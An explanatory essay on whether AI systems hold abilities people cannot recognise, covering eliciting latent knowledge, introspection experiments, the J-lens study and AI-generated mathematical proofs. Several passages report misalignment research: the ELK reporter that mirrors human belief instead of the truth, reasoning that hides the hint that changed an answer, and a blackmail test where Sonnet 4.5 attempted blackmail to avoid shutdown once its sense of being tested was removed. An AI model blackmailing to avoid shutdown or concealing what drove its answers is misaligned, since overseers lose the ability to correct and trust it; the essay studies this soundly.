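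A chess player benefits from finding better moves even if she can't explain them, but according to the extract, scientists would probably be dissatisfied with methods they could not fully explain to their peers. Although Kim has no guarantee that people will learn anything from complex scientific networks, she told Huckins that she feels some urgency about trying because of her young children. She wants them to grow up able to become experts in something and to have the satisfaction of understanding it deeply.

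## Whether models can describe their own abilities

AlphaZero can only play moves, so Schut and colleagues had to work out its concepts from its activations. A language model can answer questions, so the easiest way to find its unrecognised abilities would be to ask it for a list. If the list included reading an obsolete shorthand, someone could test the model on a page of it. But the list might omit some abilities, and the model's answers are hardest to trust on subjects where people cannot check them.

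### The diamond and the camera

Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) describe this difficulty in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, a report for the non-profit Alignment Research Center. They imagine an AI system that guards a diamond in a vault. One part of the system, the predictor, takes a camera's footage so far and a proposed sequence of actions, and predicts what the camera will show next. People watch the predicted video and approve the actions if the diamond looks safe.

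Some plans are too complicated for people to follow, and one of them might let a thief take the diamond and leave a picture of it in front of the camera. The predicted video would look perfect, but to predict it correctly, the predictor must represent the picture somewhere in its activations. Christiano and colleagues call such information latent knowledge. They want to train a second part of the system, the reporter, to read the activations and answer questions such as "Is the diamond still in the room?"

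Let *z* be the predictor's activations, *v* the video and *a* the actions. Two kinds of reporter could come out of the training:

- The direct translator answers *T*(*z*), which converts the information in the activations into human terms.
- The human simulator answers *B*(*v*, *a*), which is what a person would believe after seeing the video and the actions.

The training labels come from people, so every label is also *B*(*v*, *a*). When people judge a case correctly, the two reporters give the same answer. When people are wrong, the simulator matches the label, and the translator is penalised for its correct answer. If developers leave out every case that might fool people, they only make the two reporters' training errors equal.

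Christiano and colleagues tried to break this tie and found a flaw in each attempt. For example, one person could operate the vault, try to fool a second person, and then write the labels herself, since she knows what she did. These labels would rule out a reporter that imitates the second person, but not one that works out everything a well-informed person could. That reporter would still miss tampering based on physics nobody knows.

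Another idea is to prefer reporters that rely on early stages of the predictor's computation, because the predictor should compute what happens to the diamond before it computes the picture. But suppose a thief disables the camera first and decides later whether to steal. People will believe the diamond is safe whatever the thief decides, so the predictor can compute their belief before it computes whether the diamond is safe. A reporter that uses the earliest available answer could therefore report the belief instead.

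### When the concepts do not match

How hard the translation is also depends on how the predictor's concepts relate to human ones. A person may think of the diamond as being in the vault, in a thief's bag or out of the country. A predictor might instead represent what is at each point in space. That is easy to translate, because the reporter can find the points that contain diamond and check where they are.

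If the predictor represents only atoms, even counting the people in the room takes a long calculation. Simulating a person's beliefs might then be simpler than translating the predictor's knowledge into human concepts, so a preference for simple reporters would favour the wrong one. A predictor could also use higher-level concepts than ours. It might forecast a society's future from principles about how ideas spread, without representing what any individual wants. Christiano and colleagues worry most about messy mismatches that fit neither description. They call the problem of correctly matching the predictor's concepts to ours "ontology identification", where an ontology is the set of concepts used to describe the world.

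Even in these cases, people understand the question about the diamond and would understand the answer. Christiano and colleagues deliberately consider only clear mistakes about ordinary facts. Their problem is therefore closer to an unrecognised capability than to an incomprehensible one, although it would be harder to solve if the predictor used concepts that people could not understand.

One proposal in the Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* considers two situations with identical camera footage, but in one of them a diamond has been stolen. A reporter is a system trained to answer questions about what an AI model knows. If it only says what a human would conclude from the footage, it has to give the same answer in both situations, so training could reward reporters whose answers differ. But a dishonest reporter could earn that reward by varying something irrelevant, such as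 its choice of words.

EleutherAI's page for a later project, *Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, describes asking the model what it thinks as the most common approach. In 2023, Alex Mallen and colleagues at EleutherAI tried probes instead. They fine-tuned language models to make systematic errors whenever the name "Bob" appeared in the prompt. Probes on the middle layers usually still detected the right answer. The best kind of probe recovered 89% of the difference in AUC between truthful and untruthful contexts, and 75% on questions harder than those used to train it.

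This is encouraging, because developers would need to train a reporter on easy questions and rely on it for hard ones. But the experimenters also knew the answers to the hard questions, and the models were using concepts that people share. The experiment does not address ontology identification or the Alignment Research Center's demand for a method that works in the worst case.

### Injecting a known concept

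To check what a model reports about itself, researchers need to know the right answer, and one way to know it is to train a trait into the model. Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned models to make risky decisions, and the models could then describe themselves as risk-seeking when asked. Felix Binder and colleagues found that a model could predict its own behaviour better than a second model trained on records of that behaviour.

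Lindsey (2025), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, put the right answer directly into the activations of Anthropic's Claude models. The procedure was:

1. Record the activations *a* just before the model answers "Tell me about bread", and subtract the average for other words. The result is a vector *v* for bread.
2. Tell the model that an experimenter may inject a "thought" into its network, and ask whether it detects one and what it is about.
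3. While the model reads the question and answers, add the vector to the activations *h* in one layer, so that they become *h* + α*v*, where α sets the strength.
4. Have another model judge whether the answer reports an injection and names the concept.

Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded on about 20% of trials at the best layer and injection strength, and less often at other settings. In 100 trials without an injection, the production models never claimed to detect one, so their true false-alarm rate is probably below 3%.

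Lindsey tested several simpler explanations. Injections did not make the model say "yes" to unrelated questions whose answer was "no", so it was not saying "yes" to everything. To check whether the model reported injections only as a way to mention the injected concept, such as bread, he invited it to talk about a concept of its choice if it detected nothing. It still detected 18% of the injections. In the successful trials, it also reported an injection before mentioning the concept, so it could not have inferred the injection from its own words.

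In another experiment, he wrote an out-of-place word such as "bread" into the model's reply and asked whether the model had meant to say it. The model usually apologised and said the word was an accident. When he also injected the vector for that word into the model's activations before the reply, the model more often said, falsely, that it had meant to say the word, and sometimes made up a reason. Its answer therefore depended on its earlier activations.

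### Noticing without naming

*Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (Lederman and Mahowald, 2026) repeated the main experiment with 821 concepts on two large models with public weights. Depending on the layer, Qwen3-235B reported between 3.6% and 53.9% of the injections, but named the right concept in only 1.3% to 13.9% of trials. Llama 3.1 405B showed a similar gap. Neither model gave a false alarm, though Qwen had only 30 control trials and Llama had 50.

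When Qwen named a wrong concept, it named "apple" 74.8% of the time. If it partly recognised the injected concept, its wrong guesses should be related to that concept, but they were not. Its right guesses may not require recognition either, because the injection itself pushes the model towards saying the word. When Lederman and Mahowald stopped the injection before the reply began, correct naming fell sharply, but detection of the injection fell much less.

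They also found that Qwen would agree to strange claims under injection. At one setting, it said it felt as though it had hands in 29% of trials, and agreed that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow in 16.3%. At the same layer, it reported real injections more often than it agreed to either claim. But at many other layers, it was as likely to say that another model had received an injection as that it had itself, so high detection rates at those layers are weak evidence that it can detect injections into itself.

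Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, question what the models are detecting. In Lindsey's trials, the activations were unusual if and only if he had changed them, so a model that could detect only unusual states would do as well as one that could detect the change itself. Singh and colleagues added trials in which the prompt pushed the model towards a concept but they did not change its activations directly. Four models with public weights often mistook these trials for injections, even when instructed to distinguish the two. The researchers could not run the same test on the Claude models that Lindsey used.

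They also argue that accuracy alone could never settle the matter. A one-line program could print "my activations were altered" whenever the activations exceeded some total size. It would detect injections reliably without representing anything about its own state.

The mechanism in real models is more complicated. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (Macar et al., 2026) traces it in Gemma3-27B, one of Google's public models. By default, a group of "gate" features pushes the model towards answering "no". An injection activates features in earlier layers that suppress the gates. These early features differ between injections, but they act on the same gates. The model names the concept using largely separate mechanisms in later layers, which fits Lederman and Mahowald's results.

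The base version of Gemma reported an injection about 40% of the time, whether or not there was one. Another model, whose developers published a copy from each stage of training, became able to tell the difference when it was trained on pairs of better and worse answers. Macar and colleagues suspected that training also teaches models to deny having thoughts. When they removed the direction in Gemma's activations associated with refusing requests, detection rose from 10.8% to 63.8% and false alarms from zero to 7.3%.

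Scores also depend on the prompt. In *Latent Introspection* (2026), an injection earlier in the conversation had almost no effect on a model's answers by default. After the model read a document explaining how it might be able to access earlier activations, it identified 39.9% of the injections, with a false alarm rate of 0.8%. So these scores, like those for any other ability, are lower bounds.

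However, better elicitation may not help much with unrecognised abilities. The best-supported finding is that some models can detect that their activations are unusual, and an ability a model has had since training would not make its activations unusual.

### Words a model is ready to say

Anthropic's researchers have also looked for the part of a model's activations that the model can put into words. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., July 2026) describes a method for finding it, which the researchers applied mostly to Claude Sonnet 4.5.

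Suppose someone changes the activations in a middle layer very slightly. The change affects the final layer at that token and at every later one, and so makes some words more likely. Gurnee and colleagues measured these effects over 1,000 texts and averaged them into a table of numbers *J* for each layer. If *h* is the layer's activations and *u* is the direction that the final layer uses for a given word, then

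score of the word = *u* · (*J* *h*)

leaving out a rescaling step. The words with the highest scores are those that the activations would, on average, make the model more likely to say now or later. The averaging removes effects peculiar to one text. Such a table is called a Jacobian in mathematics, so the researchers named the method the Jacobian lens, or J-lens. The J-space consists of the patterns one can build from a small number of these word directions, usually no more than 25.

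For the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the J-lens gave a high score to "spider", which appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. The researchers then swapped the strengths of the "spider" and "ant" directions in the model's activations and left everything else unchanged. The model's answer changed from 8 to 6.

The method picks out directions by their effect on words, so it would be unsurprising if this swap had made the model say "ant". The change to 6 is better evidence, since the model must have used "ant" to work out a different word. Swapping "spider" also had its effect earlier in the network than swapping "8" directly, which suggests that the result wasn't simply due to the "spider" direction containing some "8". Across 50 questions like this one, the swap produced the intended answer 70% of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and 54% of the time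 in the smaller Haiku 4.5.

Gurnee and colleagues also had to show that the J-space does something the rest of the activations don't. They found concept vectors without using the J-lens, split each into its J-space part and the remainder, and swapped one part at a time.

| Test | J-space part swapped | Remainder swapped | Remainder swapped, J-space held fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model names an item it has thought of (new item among its top five words) | 59% | 5% | No effect |
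| The model answers a two-step question (new answer comes first) | 61% | 28% | 6% |

The J-space part accounted for only about 6% to 15% of the variance in these vectors, but most of the influence on the answers went through it.

### Processing that bypasses the J-space

Next, the researchers gave Sonnet 4.5 a passage in Spanish and swapped "Spanish" for "French" in the J-space:

| Task | Answer before the swap | Answer after the swap |
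|---|---|---|
| Name the passage's language | Spanish | French |
| Name a famous author in that language | Gabriel García Márquez | Victor Hugo |
| Continue the passage | Fluent Spanish | Fluent Spanish |
| Say whether the passage changes language partway (it does) | Yes | Yes |

The swap evidently left some of the model's information about the language unchanged, and the model uses that information to write Spanish. If asked after the swap which language it had been reading, the model would answer "French" and continue writing in Spanish.

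Character counts gave a similar result. When the model only had to break its lines at the right width, no numbers appeared in the J-space, and swapping counts in the forties for counts in the sixties did not change the line breaks. When the researchers asked how long the lines were, numbers appeared there, and the same swap changed the answer from 46 to 65. So when the model is asked to report a quantity, it can use a different representation from the one it uses to perform the skill. Claude's mistaken account of how it adds numbers shows a similar mismatch between report and skill.

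A broader test removed the ten strongest J-space directions at each token, except those for words the model was about to say. Sonnet 4.5 could still classify the sentiment of a text, find answers in a passage and do well on multiple-choice exams. It did much worse at translation, summaries and analogies. In the heaviest version of the test, it got almost none of the two-step questions right.

People can study processes outside the J-space, and sometimes understand them, even when the model cannot describe them. Much of what lies there appears to be low-level bookkeeping about syntax. The line-break mechanism seems to belong there too, and Anthropic's researchers had already explained it in an earlier Claude model in terms of rotating curves.

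The J-lens can also reveal assessments that a model could express but doesn't. When an auditor gave Opus 4.5 fabricated search results, the model ignored them without comment, while the J-lens showed "fake", "injection" and "fraud". In another test, Sonnet 4.5 played an office assistant that could avoid being shut down by blackmailing an executive. It never did so in 180 trials. After the researchers removed J-space directions for words such as "fake" and "scenario", it attempted blackmail in 13 of 180 trials (7%). The original test missed this behaviour at least partly because the model recognised that it was being tested. Removing directions can also disturb other reasoning, so the rate in a real office may be different.

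But the J-lens has one direction for each token in the model's vocabulary, so it can't name a concept that has no word. This limitation matters more here than in most uses. Gurnee and colleagues also say that the J-lens captures the model's verbalisable concepts only approximately, and that many important concepts take several tokens.

The study takes its title from a theory of consciousness in which the brain makes a small part of its contents available to many processes at once. Dehaene and Naccache, who helped develop the theory, comment on the study in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (2026). They are not fully independent reviewers, because the study was still changing during their exchanges with Anthropic, partly in response to their questions. Gurnee and colleagues take no position on whether Claude has experiences. Hugging Face's *J-Space*, an independent explanation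 that reproduces a small example on a public model, concludes that the results do not settle the question.

### Inventing words for what models do

In *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, John Hewitt, Robert Geirhos and Been Kim argued for making new words for concepts that have none. They see understanding AI as partly a communication problem, because people and machines divide up the world differently. A useful new word would be general enough to reuse in many situations and precise enough to tell people something. As a demonstration, they trained one new word that controls the length of a model's answers and another that makes the answers more varied.

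Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim developed the method with Oyvind Tafjord in *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization* (2025). They add a token to the model's vocabulary and use examples of some behaviour to train the numbers that represent it. The model's other weights stay fixed, so the token has to work through concepts the model already has. Then they ask the model what the token means. For a token trained on incorrect answers, one model's definition began with "a lack of complete, coherent, or meaningful answers".

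A definition like that could be a guess, so the researchers test it by putting it into a prompt in place of the token. If the model then behaves as it would with the token, the definition captures at least part of what the token does. This is a much better test than judging whether the definition sounds plausible.

A definition can also pass the test even if people would not understand it. For a token that produced very short answers, a Gemma model offered "lack" as a synonym. A person would probably be puzzled by a request for a "lack answer", but the Gemma model responded with shorter answers, and so did Gemini, another Google model. Hewitt and colleagues call such words machine-only synonyms.

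The word is odd, but everyone understands the idea of a short answer. The researchers chose this behaviour themselves, as they did flattery and wrong answers, so these experiments could not uncover a concept that only the machine has (one in M−H, in the terms of the AlphaZero study). To look for one, researchers could train a token on examples that a model groups together for no reason the researchers can see. They would then need to test the model's definition on people as well as on models, as Schut and colleagues did with grandmasters.

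### What written reasoning leaves out

Many models now write out their reasoning before they answer. Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic measured how complete this reasoning is in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). They gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured a particular answer. When the hint changed a model's answer to the one it suggested, they checked whether the written reasoning mentioned the hint.

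Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of these cases on average, and DeepSeek R1 in 39%. So in most cases a reader would have seen an argument for the answer but no sign that the hint had changed it. Both models are now old, and newer ones may have different rates. But the experimenters could detect the omissions only because they had planted the hints, and in ordinary use nobody has a record of what influenced a model's answers.

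The written steps can still help the model reach its answer. In the J-space study, without its strongest J-space directions, Sonnet 4.5 solved mathematical word problems much better when it could write out its reasoning than when it had to answer at once. Gurnee and colleagues think that writing down the intermediate results reduced the need to hold them in the J-space. Someone reading that reasoning would see results the model depended on, but a hint isn't necessarily an intermediate result, and the model can follow one without writing it down.

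## Mathematical proofs that are checked before they are understood

A model's written reasoning can leave out what led it to an answer. This does less harm in mathematics, because a proof's validity doesn't depend on how it was found, and a computer can check a proof that nobody understands. Mathematicians can therefore know that a result is correct well before they understand why.

### What a proof assistant checks

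A proof assistant is a program that checks proofs written in a formal language. In Lean, one such program, an author writes definitions, the statement of a theorem, and a proof in which every step must follow by fixed logical rules from axioms, definitions and earlier results. A small core program, the kernel, checks each step and rejects the proof if any step breaks a rule. The rules are the same whatever the theorem's subject or difficulty.

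People still have to check that the formal statement matches what they meant. For example, Lean's subtraction for natural numbers stops at zero, so 3 − 5 is 0, and someone who forgets this may prove something quite different from what they intended. People should also have Lean list the assumptions behind the proof, since an author can leave a gap or add an axiom. These checks are usually far less work than checking the proof, because a theorem that takes a page to state may take hundreds of pages to prove.

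A valid proof may teach its readers nothing. One way to prove that the numbers from 1 to 100 add up to 5,050 is to add them one at a time. Another is to pair 1 with 100, 2 with 99 and so on, which makes 50 pairs that each add up to 101. The proof checker Lean would accept either proof, but only the second gives a shortcut for adding the numbers from 1 to 1,000.

### The four-colour theorem

Mathematicians have argued about such proofs since 1976, when Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken used a computer to prove the four-colour theorem. According to the theorem, four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that no two neighbouring regions match.

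Appel and Haken supposed that some maps need five colours, and considered one with the fewest regions. They showed that it must contain at least one arrangement of regions from a list of well over a thousand. A computer then took more than a thousand hours to check that any map containing one of these arrangements could be replaced by a smaller map that also needs five colours. This contradicts the choice of a map with the fewest regions, so no map needs five colours.

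A mathematician could follow this strategy, but nobody could check all the cases by hand, and the cases gave no simple reason why four colours are enough. In 1997 Neil Robertson and colleagues cut the list to 633 arrangements. In 2005 Georges Gonthier checked the proof with Coq, another proof assistant. His check removed almost all remaining doubt that the theorem was true, but did not make it any clearer why.

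In 1879, Alfred Kempe published a proof of the four colour theorem that was short and readable but wrong. Mathematicians accepted it for eleven years before Percy Heawood found the mistake. Kempe's readers had still learned something, since Appel and Haken's proof, almost a century later, builds on his method of swapping colours.

### The Navier–Stokes proof

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow. For about 90 years, mathematicians did not know whether a smooth flow in three dimensions can break down in a finite time. In September 2026, OpenAI announced in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* that it can, and published a proof by an unreleased internal system, along with a Lean version. International Business Times' *OpenAI Says AI Agents Solved $1M Navier-Stokes Math Problem In 88 Hours* reported that about 10,000 AI agents had searched for the proof for 88 hours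 and another model had spent 17 hours formalising it. The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers a $1 million prize for a solution, had not yet accepted the proof.

Two weeks later, few mathematicians thought the proof was wrong, because the Lean code had compiled as expected. But they had got very little from the 166-page paper, according to NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026). James Maynard of Oxford said it had been very difficult to extract any human understanding from it. Javier Gómez-Serrano of Brown University complained that the paper does not separate its important parts from routine ones or show how its ideas lead to one another. He thinks it could advance the field after some serious rewriting.

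These are mostly complaints about bad writing. Two weeks is also too short a time to show that people cannot understand the proof. It is harder to say how new its ideas were. Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic had been working on a related problem with AI tools, and Buckmaster believes OpenAI knew more about their approach than it admitted. OpenAI denies using their prompts or proofs.

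### 722 manuscripts at once

On 6 October OpenAI released 722 manuscripts written by an unreleased model, grouped into 372 families of related results. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that the company had given the model about 4,000 problems, and that most results took about as much computing as three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro. The Indian Express' *OpenAI releases 372 groups of math results from unreleased frontier AI model* reports that nearly all the results came from a single agent answering a single prompt.

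Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026) reports that about 42% of the main results had a Lean version. If each family has one main result, about 156 had a Lean version and about 216 were left for people to check by reading. OpenAI warned that some of the results without a Lean version could contain errors. The next day it removed three manuscripts because of a sign error in a proof, and revised fourteen others.

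The claims about famous problems include a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns how hard it is for computers to find even approximate solutions to certain problems, and a partial result towards the Riemann Hypothesis. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reported that mathematicians had not confirmed these claims. The advisory group of mathematicians OpenAI had consulted had not endorsed them either. None of these October reports includes the number of results confirmed by outside mathematicians, so the three withdrawals give little idea of how many others may be wrong.

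A Lean version does not show whether a result is new or worth having, so people still have to judge that. The advisory group had urged AI companies to disclose the model, prompts and computing power behind such results, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI shares summaries of math problems solved by its unreleased model*. OpenAI published estimates of the computing power and summaries of the model's reasoning for ten families, but not the prompts or the model's name. It has promised to improve the writing in future releases and to fund workshops on understanding major results.

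### Who proved the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture

In November, press reports credited Claude Fable 5.2 with helping to prove the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture, a statement about the limits of quantum computers. Both 72news.ru (2026), relaying *New Scientist*, and UA.News' *AI at PSI helped solve an 18-year quantum computing problem*, relaying TechCrunch, name the model. *A proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture* (Turturean, 2026) mentions only "a non-public Anthropic model". The first-hand sources therefore do not confirm which Anthropic model it was.

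According to the paper, AI models produced its mathematical statements, which is more than "helping" suggests. David Turturean, who works at the start-up Physical Superintelligence (PSI), chose the problem and built the software in which many copies of the model proposed, combined and tested ideas. He then reviewed and edited the model's draft. Root.cz's *Důkaz významné matematické domněnky o kvantových počítačích nalezen s pomocí AI* (2026) reports that the system found a complete proof on its third day and later improved it twice.

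People had been trying to prove the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture since 2008. Aaronson (2019) records in *The Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture (2008-2019)* that Nathan Keller and Ohad Klein announced a proof in 2019, but withdrew it after Paata Ivanishvili found what looked like a fatal flaw in one lemma. Turturean reports that Lean has checked the new proof, which makes a hidden flaw of that kind very unlikely. Turturean's paper had not been peer reviewed when it appeared.

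### What the conjecture says

Quantum computers can solve some problems with exponentially fewer looks at the input than ordinary computers need, but in the best-known examples the input has a special structure, such as a repeating pattern. Scott Aaronson and Andris Ambainis wanted to show that such structure is necessary. They reduced the question to one about polynomials.

Let *p* be a polynomial in *n* variables, each of which is 0 or 1. Suppose that its values always lie between 0 and 1 and that no term multiplies more than *d* variables together. The influence of variable *i* is

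Inf*ᵢ*(*p*) = average of (*p*(*x*) − *p*(*x* with bit *i* flipped))²

over all inputs *x*. Aaronson and Ambainis conjectured that if the values of *p* vary much and *d* is small, some variable must have a fairly large influence. Turturean's paper proves that for some *i*,

Inf*ᵢ*(*p*) ≥ (Var(*p*)/*d*)⁷

where Var(*p*) is the variance of the values. To connect this with computers, suppose a quantum algorithm looks at its input *T* times. Its probability of answering "yes" is a polynomial of this kind with *d* at most 2*T*. An ordinary computer can read the most influential bit, put its value into the polynomial and repeat, and it will soon have a good estimate of that probability for most inputs.

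A small mistake in the formal statement of the conjecture could make a proof worthless. Suppose someone had required *p* to stay between 0 and 1 for all real inputs, instead of only for inputs made up of zeros and ones. A polynomial bounded everywhere is constant, so its variance is zero. No polynomial would then meet the conditions of the theorem, and Lean would accept a very short proof of it. Turturean quotes the original conjecture beside his own version so that readers can compare the two.

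### Whether the ideas were new

Before publishing, PSI sent the proof to four researchers at MIT and Stanford, who rewrote it for specialists. *Proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis Conjecture* (Blanc, Docter and colleagues, 2026) divides the proof into four main steps and compares each with earlier work.

The proof uses fractional certificates, which put a price *aᵢ* ≥ 0 on each variable. For a given input *x*, the prices must satisfy

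|*p*(*x*) − *p*(*y*)| ≤ sum of *aᵢ* over the variables where *x* and *y* differ

for every other input *y*. The cost of the certificate is the sum of all its prices. Agarwal and Ben-David had already proved that every input has a certificate whose cost is at most a constant times *d*². What remained was to show that cheap certificates force some variable to be influential.

In 2023 Shachar Lovett and Jiapeng Zhang had proposed a way to do this, by asking only whether *p*(*x*) is above some threshold *t*. That turns *p* into a function *f* that outputs 1 or 0. But their plan relied on an inequality they could not prove, and both new papers describe a counterexample to it. Turturean's paper has a different inequality:

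largest influence of any variable on *f* ≥ 4*UV*

Here *U* is the average over all inputs of 1/cost, with inputs where *f* = 0 counted as zero, and *V* is the same with 0 and 1 exchanged. Suppose *f* outputs 1 only if both of its two bits are 1. At the input 11, flipping either bit changes the output, so each bit must have a price of 1 and the cost is 2. The other three inputs have certificates of cost 1. At 00, for example, only flipping both bits changes the output, so prices of 1/2 and 1/2 are enough. So *U* is 1/4 × 1/2 = 1/8, *V* is 3/4, and 4*UV* is 3/8. Each bit has an influence of 1/2, which is consistent with the inequality.

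Blanc and colleagues say that using an average is new. The certificates for *f* come from dividing those for *p* by |*p*(*x*) − *t*|, so they become extremely large when *p*(*x*) is close to the threshold. If the certificates for four inputs have sizes 2, 2, 2 and 200, the average of 1/size is still about 0.38, but a bound based on the largest size would use 1/200. An inequality from 2005 already gave a bound based on the largest size, but that bound is too weak here.

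Proving the new inequality requires matching up the inputs for which *f* outputs 1, so that each differs from its partner in nearly every bit, including certain bits chosen in advance. Blanc and colleagues give an easy way to do this when no bits are chosen in advance. But the obvious ways of adjusting such a matching so that partners also differ in the chosen bits can fail with as few as three variables.

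Turturean's paper avoids constructing the matching at all. It writes down a matrix whose determinant has one term for each possible matching, some with plus signs and some with minus signs. With a single bit and both inputs in the set, the determinant is

*s* × *s* − 1 × 1 = *s*² − 1

The *s*² comes from matching each input with itself, which gives two errors, and the −1 comes from swapping the inputs, which gives none. In larger cases many terms cancel, but the proof shows that a term with few enough errors always survives. Some matching must have produced that term, so a suitable matching exists, although the proof doesn't identify it.

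| Part of the proof | Closest earlier result | What was new |
|---|---|---|
| Polynomials of low degree have cheap certificates | Agarwal and Ben-David's bound | Nothing essential |
| Cheap certificates force an influential variable | Lovett and Zhang's plan; the 2005 inequality | A bound that uses average costs |
| Comparing certificates for all pairs of inputs with different outputs | The Poincaré inequality, which covers certificates with prices of 0 or 1 | Covers fractional prices |
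| Matching each input with a near-opposite | David Reimer's "butterfly lemma" (2000) | A limit on errors in each bit, and a proof by determinants |

The proof in Turturean's preprint largely combines familiar ideas in an unfamiliar way, but it also contains an inequality and a determinant argument that seem to have been new to specialists. The preprint has about 60 pages. On 10 November, four days after it appeared, Huffstutler, Miloschewsky and Podder (2026) published a proof of only a few pages in *A short proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture via the completion framework*. They had spent four months on their own approach with the help of ChatGPT and had lacked one ingredient, which a special case of Turturean's inequality supplied. They proved that case again themselves.

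People used the inequality in an argument that the model had not written, which is good evidence that they understood it. Schut and colleagues similarly tested grandmasters on new positions rather than the ones they had studied. However, UA.News reports that Aaronson considered the proof correct although he did not fully understand it.

### Whether a checked proof is enough

The physicist Krenn hopes that tools can break baffling solutions into manageable pieces. 72news.ru reports that he says a future full of results that people can check but not understand would be a dystopia for science, because the whole aim of physics is to understand everything from first principles.

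Blanc and colleagues broke up the Aaronson–Ambainis proof in much this way, using Anthropic's public models. That is encouraging for Krenn, but a proof is easier to break up because it already consists of steps. A network that predicts the outcome of an experiment may produce only the prediction. Small pieces also don't always make a result easier to understand. The four-colour proof already consists of hundreds of separate cases, and dividing it further would probably not explain why four colours suffice.

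Whether verification is enough depends on what people want from the result. Theorems that assumed the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture now hold without that assumption, and people can use them without reading the proof. According to UA.News, Turturean sees the result as a negative one that lets researchers stop pursuing a particular approach, and for that they only need to know that it is true. But Huffstutler and colleagues needed the inequality inside the proof, so knowing that Lean had accepted the proof would not have been enough. For Maynard, the Navier–Stokes problem was about "the human understanding behind it" as well as the answer.

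In other sciences, accurate predictions can be useful without proof or explanation. In Stanford University's *Is data advancing science at the cost of deeper insight?*, Grace Huckins gives the example of AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins. Nobody understands how AlphaFold makes its predictions, but researchers have used it to design small proteins that could improve cancer treatment. Its predictions can also serve as data for testing ideas about how proteins fold. Huckins worries that scientists may give understanding a lower priority now that many practical benefits no longer depend on it. Predictions also need a different kind of check from proofs, since Lean can't check whether a protein really has the predicted shape.

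### Abilities that nobody can state

Lean can check a claim only after someone has stated it precisely. OpenAI gave its model about 4,000 problems, and Turturean chose a conjecture stated 18 years earlier. If a system has an ability that nobody can describe, there is no theorem about it to check.

The certificate inequality is a partial exception because the model stated it without being asked. It uses concepts specialists already had, so they could understand it at once. It shows that AI can find something people have missed, even where they were looking hard, but it is not an example of something people cannot grasp.

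A proof in Lean is unlikely to provide such an example, because its steps follow simple rules and a patient person could check any of them. That person could still follow every step without understanding the whole proof. The same is true of Deutsch's argument about universal explainers.

According to 72news.ru, PSI now wants AI to pose new questions as well as answer old ones. Lean could check the answers to those questions too, but people would still have to work out why they matter.
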